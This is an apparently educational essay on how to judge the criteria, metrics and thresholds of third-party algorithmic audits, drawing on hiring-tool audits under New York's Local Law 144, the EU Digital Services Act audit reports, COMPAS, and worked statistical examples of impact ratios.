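# How to evaluate the criteria and methods of third-party algorithmic audits

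## What a third-party audit consists of and how it can be wrong

In a third-party algorithmic audit, outsiders examine an automated system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria. Auditors have examined hiring software, search engines, face recognition, the risk scores that courts use in bail and sentencing, and the most capable AI models. An audit may result in a certificate or a newspaper article. In each case, people who cannot inspect the system themselves want reliable information about it.

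In an invented example, a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer uses it to rank 1,000 applicants, half men and half women, and shortlists those ranked highest. Before renewing the contract, the employer wants an outside opinion on whether the tool disadvantages women. The software company is the auditee, the organisation whose system the auditors examine.

### Criteria, evidence, judgement, report

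*Auditing AI*, an open-access book published by MIT Press in 2026, defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). Eleven authors wrote the book under the name Marquand House Collective. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Auditing AI* page, it aims to persuade readers that AI systems need robust audits and to teach them how to read one.

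The standards in that definition matter more than the rigour. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, ask what separates the many academic studies of Twitter from audits of it. A reasonable answer is that an auditor compares what the system does with what it was supposed to do. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) likewise ties the word to "predefined standards, regulations, or ethical guidelines".

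An audit first needs criteria, which are observable conditions that the system must meet to pass. For the ranking tool, one criterion might be that the share of women who reach the shortlist is at least 80 per cent of the share of men who do. "The tool treats women fairly" is not yet a criterion, because two honest auditors could look at the same results and disagree about whether it is true.

The auditors next gather evidence, such as the employer's records. Suppose these show that 100 of the 500 men (20 per cent) and 85 of the 500 women (17 per cent) reached the shortlist. The auditors then compute a metric, the quantity they use to decide whether the criterion is met. Here the metric is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women, it is 17 ÷ 20, or 0.85.

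Judgement is the step in which the auditors draw a conclusion from the 0.85. That figure exceeds 0.8, but they still have to decide whether the records are complete, whether 500 women are enough, and whether these applicants resemble next year's.

The auditors then report their conclusions, and the basis for them, to other people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says the report should contain the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which the conclusions stay valid, and recommendations. *Audit Cards* (2025) adds the auditor's identity and access, arguing that even a rigorous evaluation offers little insight if its authors report it selectively.

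### Who counts as a third party

In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outsider Oversight* that a second-party audit is, by convention, one that a contractual partner, such as a customer, carries out or commissions to check that the other side is keeping to the contract. ISO (2025), the international standards body, uses the term similarly in a draft of its general auditing guidance, for audits of an organisation's outside suppliers. In a third-party audit, someone engages an ostensibly independent body specifically to carry out the audit.

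Authors disagree about who counts as a third party. Raji and colleagues cite the human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar as an example of a third-party audit, although Facebook engaged a non-profit organisation for it. Their survey of audits in other industries puts private testing of children's toys in the same category as public inspection of nursing homes, although private auditors are typically paid by the company they audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, uses a stricter definition, under which contractors are second parties and only people with no contractual relationship to the audit target are third parties. Hartmann and colleagues follow this definition and apply it even to the big four accounting firms.

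Two outside researchers examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested it on deliberately biased data. The company paid for the work, and several of its employees were co-authors. When pymetrics advertised the result as a third-party audit, many members of the research community objected in an open letter. Both sides had a point. The researchers were outsiders and saw code that an uninvited auditor would almost certainly never have seen, but they depended on pymetrics for money and access.

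The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) places assessments on a scale from low to high independence rather than sorting them into two categories. That seems better, but a label is still necessary. This section uses "third-party audit" broadly to mean an examination by outsiders against stated criteria, and states for each example whether the auditee paid.

### From paired applicants to legal duties

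Much algorithm auditing descends from tests for discrimination, although the word "audit" suggests accountancy. Head and Metaxa, in *AI Auditing*, trace these tests to the 1940s, when activists visited housing providers to see whether people of colour got equal treatment. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, date the formal "audit study" to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used it. Sending testers in person could give misleading results, because two people differ in more than their race and researchers who expected discrimination might subtly produce it.

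Written applications avoided much of this. Head and Metaxa describe a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago and varied the name on the résumé. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to get a callback.

Outsiders were also finding discrimination in software. In the early 1980s, rival airlines noticed that SABRE, the booking system American Airlines ran for travel agents, kept favouring American's own flights. They collected data on this, which Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) counts among the earliest known AI audits. In 1984, after an investigation, US regulators ordered operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

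Sandvig and colleagues opened their 2014 paper with SABRE and went on to set out five designs for auditing an online platform, which later authors still use:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and harmful behaviour may appear only when the code meets particular data.
- In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask ordinary users what the platform showed them, or collect their search results with consent. The sample may contain too few people from the affected group, and memory is poor: in other survey research, social pressure on respondents has produced error rates as high as 50 per cent.
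- In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated queries and stores the answers. Without random assignment it is hard to infer causes, and scraping may break the platform's terms of service or US computer-misuse law.
- In a sock puppet audit, programs impersonate users who differ in a chosen trait. This gives the researcher the control of a classic experiment, at the price of deception, false data in a live system and the same legal risk.
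- In a crowdsourced audit, people take the place of the programs, as paid testers or volunteers. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, mainly because the law is kinder to a person acting on instructions than to a script doing the same thing.

Legislators later began to require audits. New York City did so for hiring tools in a 2021 law, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warned that audits were entering the law before the industry had agreed on their goals and procedures.

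The field's two origins have led to two views of what an auditor does. Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote *Auditing AI*, told Penn Engineering that an AI audit works out how a system behaves without direct access to its internals, and usually without the company's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues, whose model is closer to financial auditing, include "deep, secure access to non-public information" in their definition. Neither view covers everything now called an audit, so it is safer to ask which methods the auditors used.

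In a code review, auditors examine a system's source code, its settings and, where they can get it, the trained model. They might find that the ranking tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which could disadvantage women who took time out to raise children.

In black-box testing, auditors judge a system only by its outputs for inputs they choose or observe. For example, they might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the first name and compare how the system ranks them.

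An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. Raji and colleagues point out that the assessed organisation usually writes it, so the outside auditor is often checking the organisation's own account.

### False assurance and false alarm

An audit can be wrong by giving a favourable result to a system that does not meet the requirement (false assurance) or an unfavourable result to one that does (a false alarm).

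If the ranking tool disadvantages women and the auditors pass it, the first people harmed are the women it screens out, who had no part in commissioning the audit. The employer also misses good candidates and may later lose a lawsuit. The software company may lose nothing for years. If the tool is sound and the auditors fail it, the software company loses the contract or spends months repairing a fault that does not exist. The employer may go back to sorting applications by hand, which may not be any better for applicants.

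False alarms also probably come to light more often than false assurances, because a company with an unfavourable result has the data and the motive to contest it, while a rejected applicant sees only their own decision and not the overall pattern. An auditee that picks its own auditor has some reason to prefer one who errs in its favour.

An audit can give false assurance even when the auditors act in good faith. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition but did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. Raji and colleagues count this as an audit failure because for years the tests did not reveal that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. In a first-party example, Twitter tested its automatic image cropping for bias before release, but users soon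 found it cutting Black faces out of pictures. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to people using the tool in ways the testers had not foreseen.

A correct audit can also give readers false reassurance. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditors agreed to check. If an audit accurately finds that the ranking tool passes its test for sex bias, an employer may well conclude that the tool is free of bias altogether, even though the finding doesn't cover age or disability.

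### Construct validity and reliability

Many of these errors come from the measurement. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property it is said to measure. In the example, the impact ratio is based on who reaches the shortlist. Suppose interviewers work down the list and stop once they have filled the post, and the tool puts most of the shortlisted women in the bottom half. The ratio stays at 0.85, but few women meet an interviewer. If the property that matters is a fair chance at the job, the ratio does not measure it.

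Head and Metaxa describe a widely used American health care algorithm that gave patients risk scores to guide decisions about their care. Researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the algorithm used cost as a proxy for need. An auditor who had checked the scores against patients' later costs might well have passed the algorithm.

Reliability is the degree to which a repeated audit, or a second auditor, reaches the same result. A second auditor of the ranking tool might count withdrawn applications differently or get a different year's applicants. A different set of applicants can change the ratio substantially. If the applicants are a random sample of everyone who might apply, the 95 per cent interval around the observed ratio of 0.85 runs from roughly 0.65 to 1.10. This interval is based on the standard error of the ratio's logarithm,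 √(0.80/100 + 0.83/85), or about 0.13, where each term is the share of a group that the tool passed over divided by the number it selected from that group.

Suppose the requirement is a long-run ratio of at least 0.8, and auditors fail any tool whose sample ratio is below 0.8. At this sample size, they would fail a tool with a long-run ratio of 0.85 about one time in three (a false alarm) and pass a tool with a long-run ratio of 0.75 about as often (false assurance). With ten times as many applicants, both error rates drop to between 7 and 8 per cent.

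More data would not correct the error that arises when the interviewers stop halfway down the list. A hundred auditors could compute the same ratio and all miss this problem, so agreement between auditors is weak evidence that they measured the right thing. Two careful audits can also disagree, since the software company may have updated the tool in between. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, can become misleading within days or weeks.

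### The questions an evaluator must answer

Anyone carrying out an audit, or deciding how far to trust one, can check for the possible failures in order. The criteria come first because no later check can make up for criteria that any result would meet.

1. Are the criteria definite enough to support a verdict?
2. Does the metric measure what the criterion means, and what justifies the threshold?
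3. If the auditors reviewed code, what could the code have told them about the system's behaviour?
4. If they tested outputs, which inputs did they try, and what could they not see from outside?
5. If they relied on an impact assessment, which of its statements did anyone verify?
6. How often does the method find faults that are known to be there, and how often does it report faults that are not?
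7. Who chose the criteria and methods, and who paid?
8. What does the auditors' opinion cover, how confident is it, and on which matters did they decline to reach a conclusion?
9. What can a regulator reasonably require while the standards are still unsettled?

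## Checking whether the criteria can support a verdict

Auditors can test their criteria on paper, before they request a single record. Accountants and social scientists already have methods for this.

### Five tests from general assurance

Accountants often give opinions on things other than company accounts, such as an organisation's internal controls or its contribution to sustainable development. For this work, they follow rules from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), including *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000). The firms that first audited large online platforms under EU law used this standard, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026).

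Under ISAE 3000, auditors may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable, meaning they have five characteristics. The criteria in this table are invented.

| Characteristic | What it requires | A criterion that passes | A criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps its users to decide | Women reach the shortlist at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men (for an employer worried about sex bias) | The vendor trained the ranking tool on at least a million applications |
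| Completeness | The criterion omits nothing that could change the users' decision | Every recommended video carries a reason, and the reason matches the account's activity in 95 per cent of a random sample | Every recommended video carries a reason |
| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | In reply to 200 fixed requests, the chatbot gives none of the instructions on a fixed list | The chatbot handles dangerous requests responsibly |
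| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | In every demographic group, the system falsely matches fewer than 1 in 10,000 pairs of faces, on photographs the vendor has never seen | The same error rate, on photographs the vendor picked |
| Understandability | The users can understand the result | Of every 100 people entitled to a benefit, the system wrongly refuses at most two | The system's equalised-odds gap is below 0.05 (in a report for claimants) |

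The failing criterion for completeness is realistic. Solarova and colleagues cite research which found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that a reason appeared would have passed all of these false reasons.

Under the standard, vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. The IAASB otherwise leaves the balance between the five characteristics to professional judgement, and warns that criteria which suit a regulator may not suit a broader readership. Reliability also depends on who the auditors are. ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes reliability as consistency between "similarly qualified practitioners". A data scientist and an accountant might well disagree about whether a sample of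 recommendations was representative, so a criterion that needs special expertise should specify that expertise.

If the criteria are unsuitable and the client won't change them, auditors must turn the work down unless the law requires them to do it. In that case, they may not claim to have followed the standard. Auditors who discover the problem after starting must consider withdrawing, and if they stay, they cannot give a clean conclusion. Alternatively, auditors can cover only the part of the subject for which suitable criteria exist and make that limit clear to readers.

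### From a property to a threshold

The five tests apply to a finished criterion. They offer little help with evaluating how a word like "fair" was turned into a number, which is a step where errors enter. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) traces many of the known harms of automated systems to weak construct validity, and an auditor's metric can have the same fault.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into stages. People start with a broad idea that has many meanings, narrow it to an explicit definition, build instruments to measure what they have defined (such as a classifier or guidelines for human annotators), and apply those instruments to data. An audit needs one more stage, which is to set a threshold for deciding whether the measurement is a pass or a fail.

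Choosing a definition of fairness means choosing between values, even if the definition looks mathematical. Jacobs and Wallach use the example of COMPAS, which scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. An investigation found that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, its maker, replied that the tool was fair because the same share of high-scoring defendants reoffended in both groups.

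Both claims can be true at once. Take two groups of 100 defendants, in which 50 people in group A and 20 in group B reoffend. A tool flags 50 people in group A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 reoffend. In each group, 60 per cent of the people flagged reoffend, so the tool passes Northpointe's test. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend (40 per cent), and only 8 of the 80 in group B (10 per cent). When the groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect tool can satisfy both definitions.

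An auditor whose criterion was "the tool treats both groups fairly" could therefore pass or fail this tool on identical data. Jacobs and Wallach object that a choice between values was hidden in the mathematics, where the people most affected by it could not see it. If auditors write the definition down separately from the instrument, people with no technical training can dispute it. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, a team wants to measure text that demeans social groups. Disabled people might tell the team that its definition omits calling them "inspirational", a gap they could hardly have found by reading a classifier's code.

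Even when the definition is settled, the metric can fail to measure it. COMPAS counts as reoffending "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never led to an arrest. Comparing its scores with those of another tool that relies on arrests would not reveal this defect, because both tools would share it. Jacobs and Wallach also discuss Universal Credit, a British benefits system that measured monthly income by adding up the wages a claimant received within a rolling month. Someone paid a £1,000 monthly salary on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The system would still have met a criterion that required it to add up correctly all wages received in the period.

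The results of applying an instrument depend on the data and the people who label it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are widely used tests of whether language models produce stereotypes. According to Wallach and colleagues, both give only a general definition of a stereotype and leave the rest to paid annotators, who may disagree about whether a factually true generalisation counts. Any such disagreement also affects a criterion that sets a maximum score on either test. Repeating a measurement can expose this kind of problem. One formula for rating American teachers gave the same experienced teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

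Measurement theory is less helpful for setting the threshold. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree, but an audit usually has to end in a yes or a no, so somebody must decide how much is enough and give a reason. The 80 per cent in the ranking-tool example is such a cut-off, and the definition of an impact ratio gives no reason to choose it over 70 or 90. People also change their behaviour once they know the number. When school districts began to use teachers' scores in decisions about their jobs, teachers taught to the test.

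### Turning a legal norm into checkable conditions

Laws seldom specify metrics for judging compliance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes addressing this with a criterion audit, in which an independent outsider decides whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard by checking it against a public list of conditions. Auditors must be able to verify each condition with evidence they can obtain, and to reach an unambiguous opinion on it. The system complies only if it meets all the conditions.

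Lam and colleagues use the example of New York City's law on hiring tools, which requires at least an assessment of whether a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups at different rates. They identified the decisions a company must make before it can calculate these rates, and turned them into eight conditions. For example, the company has to define the tool, describe the dataset, state which demographic categories the data can support, and say what counts as a positive outcome for a candidate. More detailed conditions fall under these eight, such as a requirement that the company justify its choice of positive outcome so that an auditor can judge whether interviews or hires would be the better basis for the rate.

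They then added six conditions on governance and risk assessment, which the law does not mention. Among other things, whoever is responsible for bias risks must have enough influence to affect changes to the product. They reason that an auditor cannot trust a selection rate without knowing why the company calculates it that way. For example, if the company's risk assessment records that candidates on the first page of results are far more likely to get an interview, the auditor knows to check whether the metric takes page position into account.

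This is sensible, but it means an auditor can fail a company on a governance condition that New York's law does not require, and the company could fairly call that a false alarm. The audit report should at least show readers which conditions come from the law and which the auditors added.

The method also cannot make up for a weak law. One of the eight conditions is that the company discloses its impact ratios, and a company with very poor ratios can meet it, because the law does not require a tool to pass its audit. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the underlying law. They also disclose that they all work for a company that sells these audits, so they have practical experience of the problem and a commercial interest in the solution.

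### The rules for auditing large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a harder case than New York's law, because many of its duties rest on words such as "timely", "clear" and "proportionate". Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who work for the accounting firm KPMG, explain that it applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users. The platforms commission and pay for the audits. According to Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), the auditors must check compliance with both the Act's duties and any voluntary codes the platform has signed.

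The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. For every duty, the auditors reach a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, with a high but not absolute level of confidence. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the Act's duties negative. Before any testing, the auditors must set their criteria and a "materiality threshold", the point beyond which a deviation would affect their findings. The platform may not influence their choice of methods.

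The platform influences the auditors' criteria. Before the audit starts, it gives the auditors the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and they define the criteria "on the basis of" this information. According to the Regulation's preamble, if the platform complies by its own benchmarks but the auditors have remarks about those benchmarks, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". On that wording, a platform could set itself a lax benchmark, meet it, and still receive a favourable conclusion, with comments.

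In other passages, the European Commission expects more of the auditors. On the protection of minors, they should understand which measures would be appropriate and proportionate for the service. On risk mitigation, they must analyse whether the platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". A benchmark written by the platform cannot settle either question, so the Commission seems to want auditors to defer to the platform on some duties and judge for themselves on others, but it gives no clear rule for telling which duties call for which approach.

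### What the auditors used as criteria

The first DSA audit reports, covering 19 services, came out at the end of 2024. Holznagel read most of them for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and expected the auditors to give their own account of what each duty requires. In its report on Facebook, the accounting firm EY instead copied the text of the law into the space for audit criteria. Where Facebook had its own interpretation of an ambiguous word, EY added it as "Management's definition".

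For example, the Act requires platforms to handle users' complaints about moderation decisions in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. It also requires them to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook defined this as seven or more infringements in a year, and the penalty was a 24-hour geographical block. Holznagel calls this benchmark surprisingly friendly to infringers. Holznagel could not find anywhere in the report on Facebook where EY offered a substantive interpretation of the Act or explained why Facebook's reading was inadequate.

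The 72-hour criterion does well on reliability, since any two auditors with the same timestamps should agree. The step from the property (timeliness) to the threshold (72 hours) is weaker, because nothing shows that three days is timely for, say, a shop whose page Facebook has wrongly taken down. An auditor who uses this criterion learns whether Facebook follows its own reading of the law. This is useful, but Article 37 requires an assessment of compliance with the law itself.

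FTI Consulting, which audited X, did somewhat better. The Act requires terms and conditions to be in clear, plain and intelligible language, and FTI applied specific readability tests to X's terms and disclosed the benchmark. But Holznagel notes that FTI mostly left its criteria implicit. Readability tests also capture only part of what the Act requires, since many count syllables and words per sentence, and a short sentence can still mislead. However, disclosing the benchmark lets readers challenge it, which they can't do when a criterion only repeats the words "clear" and "plain".

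*From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compares the first reports on recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees. Platforms that offer several versions of this software must make the choice between them "directly and easily accessible". A longer version of the article from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, where Chapman works, tabulates each report's definitions. The last column of the table here applies the tests from earlier in this section.

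| Platform and auditor | Definition of "directly and easily accessible" | Weakness as a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (EY) | "intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points" | Replaces one vague phrase with another |
| Snap (EY) | Visible, with clear headings, and "available to all users" | An option several menus deep can still be available to everyone |
| Pinterest (EY) | A pop-up on the home page at first, then two clicks through the settings | Auditors can check it, but it appears to describe what Pinterest had already built |
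| TikTok (KPMG) | Reachable from the main part of the feed, or by an intuitive route; the meaning of "easily" is redacted | Readers cannot see the whole criterion |
| YouTube (EY), X (FTI) | None | Leaves only the words of the law |

Chapman treats these differences as consequential decisions by the auditors, though the tables suggest that the platforms wrote the definitions and the auditors accepted them. Pinterest's definition is the most precise of the four but perhaps the least informative, because it describes Pinterest's own product, which can hardly fail to meet it. A platform can still fail under its own definitions, as TikTok did. It supplied detailed definitions for its duty to explain its recommender systems and the options for changing them, and its auditor recorded non-compliance.

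The second round of reports appeared in late November 2025, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). By then X had replaced FTI with another firm. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 21 platforms and two search engines. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, found that negative opinions were most common for content moderation duties. That count is hard to interpret without knowing the criteria the auditors used, since negative opinions can increase when platforms behave worse or when auditors apply stricter definitions.

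Some evidence suggests that auditors do interpret the Act when its text leaves them little choice. One article of the Act covers "commercial communications" without explicitly mentioning influencers. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, which compares platforms' rules on influencer marketing, reports that auditors appear to treat the article as a duty to disclose such marketing.

### Should auditors interpret the law?

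EY had reasons for its restraint. Its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. An accounting firm has no authority to decide what a statute means. The Commission supervises the largest platforms and assesses the evidence case by case. A firm that guessed wrongly would mislead its readers, and if every auditor read the Act in its own way, the same conduct could pass on one platform and fail on another. EY could also cite the Regulation, which requires auditors to start from the platform's benchmarks, and ISAE 3000, under which criteria set by law are presumed suitable.

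That presumption holds only "in the absence of indications to the contrary", and EY gave one. Chapman quotes EY acknowledging that it could not audit many of the duties until Facebook had added its own reading of the law or its own "definition of ambiguous terms". The text of a duty that needs such additions before it can be audited is not yet a suitable criterion, and the additions count as criteria made for that audit. The IAASB considers such criteria unsuitable if they produce a misleading report, and thinks it desirable for the intended users or the client to acknowledge that they suit the users' purposes. Facebook was the client and wrote the definitions itself, so its approval adds little.

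Holznagel argues that one must decide what a duty requires before assessing compliance with it. On this view, the Regulation's reference to platforms' benchmarks can only mean that auditors should use compatible metrics, because Article 37 takes precedence. The preamble's passage on "positive with comments" fits this reading badly, but the Regulation exists to supplement the Act, and it would be odd if it let platforms set their own standard of compliance.

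Comparability is a weaker reason for auditors to avoid interpreting the Act than it seems. Because EY declined to interpret the Act when it audited Facebook, Snap, Pinterest and YouTube, it ended up with three definitions of "directly and easily accessible" and none for YouTube. A single EY interpretation, even a mistaken one, would have made the four audits comparable. Holznagel accepts that more interpretation would make audits more subjective, and compares the result to disagreement among courts of first instance. Holznagel considers this an asset because a range of public interpretations helps everyone reach a consensus on what the law requires.

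That may be too optimistic about the years before a consensus arrives, when a platform could receive a negative opinion based on a reading that a court later rejects. Defining every term centrally is also risky. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards may not suit different platforms or keep up with changing algorithms. Chapman proposes agreeing on only a few key terms and leaving the rest open. Until those terms are agreed, auditors could report two results for each ambiguous duty. For complaints, they would state whether Facebook met its 72-hour limit, then explain whether 72 hours is timely under their own reading of the Act. Readers who reject that reading could still use the first result.

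### Testing a criterion before fieldwork

*SAAEPS 1* (2018), from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, gives accountants practical guidance on deciding whether criteria are suitable for sustainability work and on documenting that decision. Auditors of algorithms could decide and document suitability in the same way by using the steps below, illustrated with the duty to handle complaints in a timely manner.

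1. Copy out the norm and mark every word that two sensible people could read differently. Here the word is "timely".
2. Define each marked word. Record who wrote the definition and which alternatives they rejected.
3. Specify the metric in full. Does the clock stop at the first automated reply or at the final decision? Does it cover all complaints in the audited year, or only those in languages the platform's moderators read?
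4. Set the threshold and the tolerance, with a reason for each, before anyone sees a result. If the platform decided 940 of 1,000 complaints within 72 hours, the criterion should already determine whether it passes.
5. Try to describe a system that would fail. If nobody can, the criterion is empty. Then try to describe a bad system that would pass. A platform that automatically rejected every complaint within a minute would meet the 72-hour limit easily, so the criterion needs a companion on the quality of decisions.
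6. Give the same dozen cases to two auditors who work separately. If they disagree, rewrite the criterion and try again with new cases.
7. Compare the definition with what the auditee already does. If the two match feature by feature, ask someone who will rely on the audit, or whom the system affects, whether they would accept it.
8. Make sure that the published report will contain the criterion in words its readers can follow, with nothing essential redacted.
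9. Adopt the criterion, repair it, narrow the audit to what it can support, or decline the work, and write down why.

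## Checking the metric and the threshold: New York's hiring audits

New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, has almost the opposite weakness to the Digital Services Act. It defines its metric with a formula, so auditors don't have to interpret a word like "timely", but it sets no threshold. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits that employers and vendors had published under the law by early November 2024. That is enough to see how a prescribed metric works in practice when companies have to report results that could harm them.

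### What the rules require

The law took effect in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer or its vendor engages the auditor, who must not have helped build or distribute the tool and must not have a financial interest in either company.

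The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how to calculate the impact ratio. Auditors compute it for two sexes, seven categories of race or ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of the two, so a full audit of one tool contains 23 ratios. Many tools give applicants a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, auditors replace the selection rate with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

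The data should normally come from real use of the tool, and auditors may pool records from several employers. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, which the rules do not define, auditors may use test data, meaning any data not from real use. They may also omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if they justify the omission and report the group's size and rate. The ratios exclude applicants of unknown sex or race, but the summary must state how many there were.

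With no pass mark, an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 has complied.

The Department illustrates the calculation with an invented résumé screener, but its tables contradict each other. In one, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, or 50 per cent, for a ratio of 0.97. In the table that also splits applicants by sex, it selects 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, both below 44 per cent, for ratios of 0.84 and 0.83. The second table has 13 fewer Hispanic applicants but 32 fewer selections, so the missing applicants can't explain the difference. Gerchick and colleagues found similar errors in real audits, including selection rates that did not match the counts printed beside them, so anyone reading one of these audits should check the arithmetic first.

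### How far one applicant can move the ratio

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A (20 per cent) and 15 of 100 in group B (15 per cent). The impact ratio is 0.75. Selecting one more applicant from group B would raise it to 0.80.

The interval given earlier for the ranking tool comes from a general formula, which shows here how much of the gap could be luck. Let the tool select *a* of the *m* applicants in group A and *b* of the *n* applicants in group B. A ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so the usual method works with its natural logarithm and converts back at the end:

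- Impact ratio: R = (b/n) ÷ (a/m) = 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75
- Standard error of ln R: s = √(1/b − 1/n + 1/a − 1/m) = √(1/15 − 1/100 + 1/200 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.246
- 95 per cent interval: R × e^(−1.96s) to R × e^(+1.96s), or about 0.46 to 1.22

These records are therefore consistent with both a tool that cuts group B's chances by more than half and one that favours group B by a fifth. Over 90 per cent of the squared error comes from group B, so adding applicants from group A would barely narrow the interval. If the tool selected 20 per cent of each group, the audit would need roughly 450 applicants from group B to keep the interval around a ratio of 1.0 above 0.8.

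The 0.75 figure is exact for a lawyer who only wants to know what happened to these 1,100 people. An employer deciding whether to keep the tool needs the interval, which the rules don't require, to judge how the tool might treat next year's applicants.

When the numbers are large, anyone who looks only for ratios below 0.8 can instead miss a real disparity. If a tool selects 20,000 of 100,000 men and 17,000 of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.85, with an interval of about 0.83 to 0.87. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that gap, and the tool would have selected 3,000 more women at the men's rate.

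In the Department's résumé example, only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selects 7 of the 17, which gives a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. A tool that ignored race and sex and selected 48 per cent of all applicants would still give a group of 17 a ratio below 0.8 at least one time in five. With 23 ratios per audit, it would not be surprising for a few to be low by chance.

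The Department introduced the 2 per cent exclusion to deal with this, but a minimum number of applicants would work better than a minimum share. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor may leave out a group of 1,900, even though its ratio would usually be accurate to within about 10 per cent. The Department's other example is a "culture fit" score for 168 applicants. Four of them are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, who make up 2.4 per cent of the pool and are therefore included. Three of the four score above the median, which ties the group for the highest scoring rate, so four people help to set the benchmark for everybody else.

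### The median is seldom the cut-off

The scoring rate has a problem that more data can't cure. Take equal numbers of men and women whose scores follow bell curves of the same shape, with the women's average a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The impact ratio then depends on how selective the employer is:

| Who gets an interview | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
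| Top half | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.82 |
| Top 10 per cent | 12.2% | 7.9% | 0.64 |
| Top 1 per cent | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.51 |

Under New York's rules, the auditor reports 0.82 even if every employer using the tool interviews only the top tenth of candidates. Gerchick and colleagues therefore call the median an unrealistic threshold and want auditors to measure disparities across the full range of scores.

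The median's one advantage is that it gives every tool a common point of comparison when an auditor pools records from a vendor's customers, who use many different cut-offs. But an employer knows its own cut-off, or can work it out from the lowest score among the candidates it invited to interview. An auditor who has this figure should also report the ratio at that cut-off.

### Where four-fifths comes from

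The 0.8 threshold that many readers of these audits treat as a pass mark comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, US federal agencies would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

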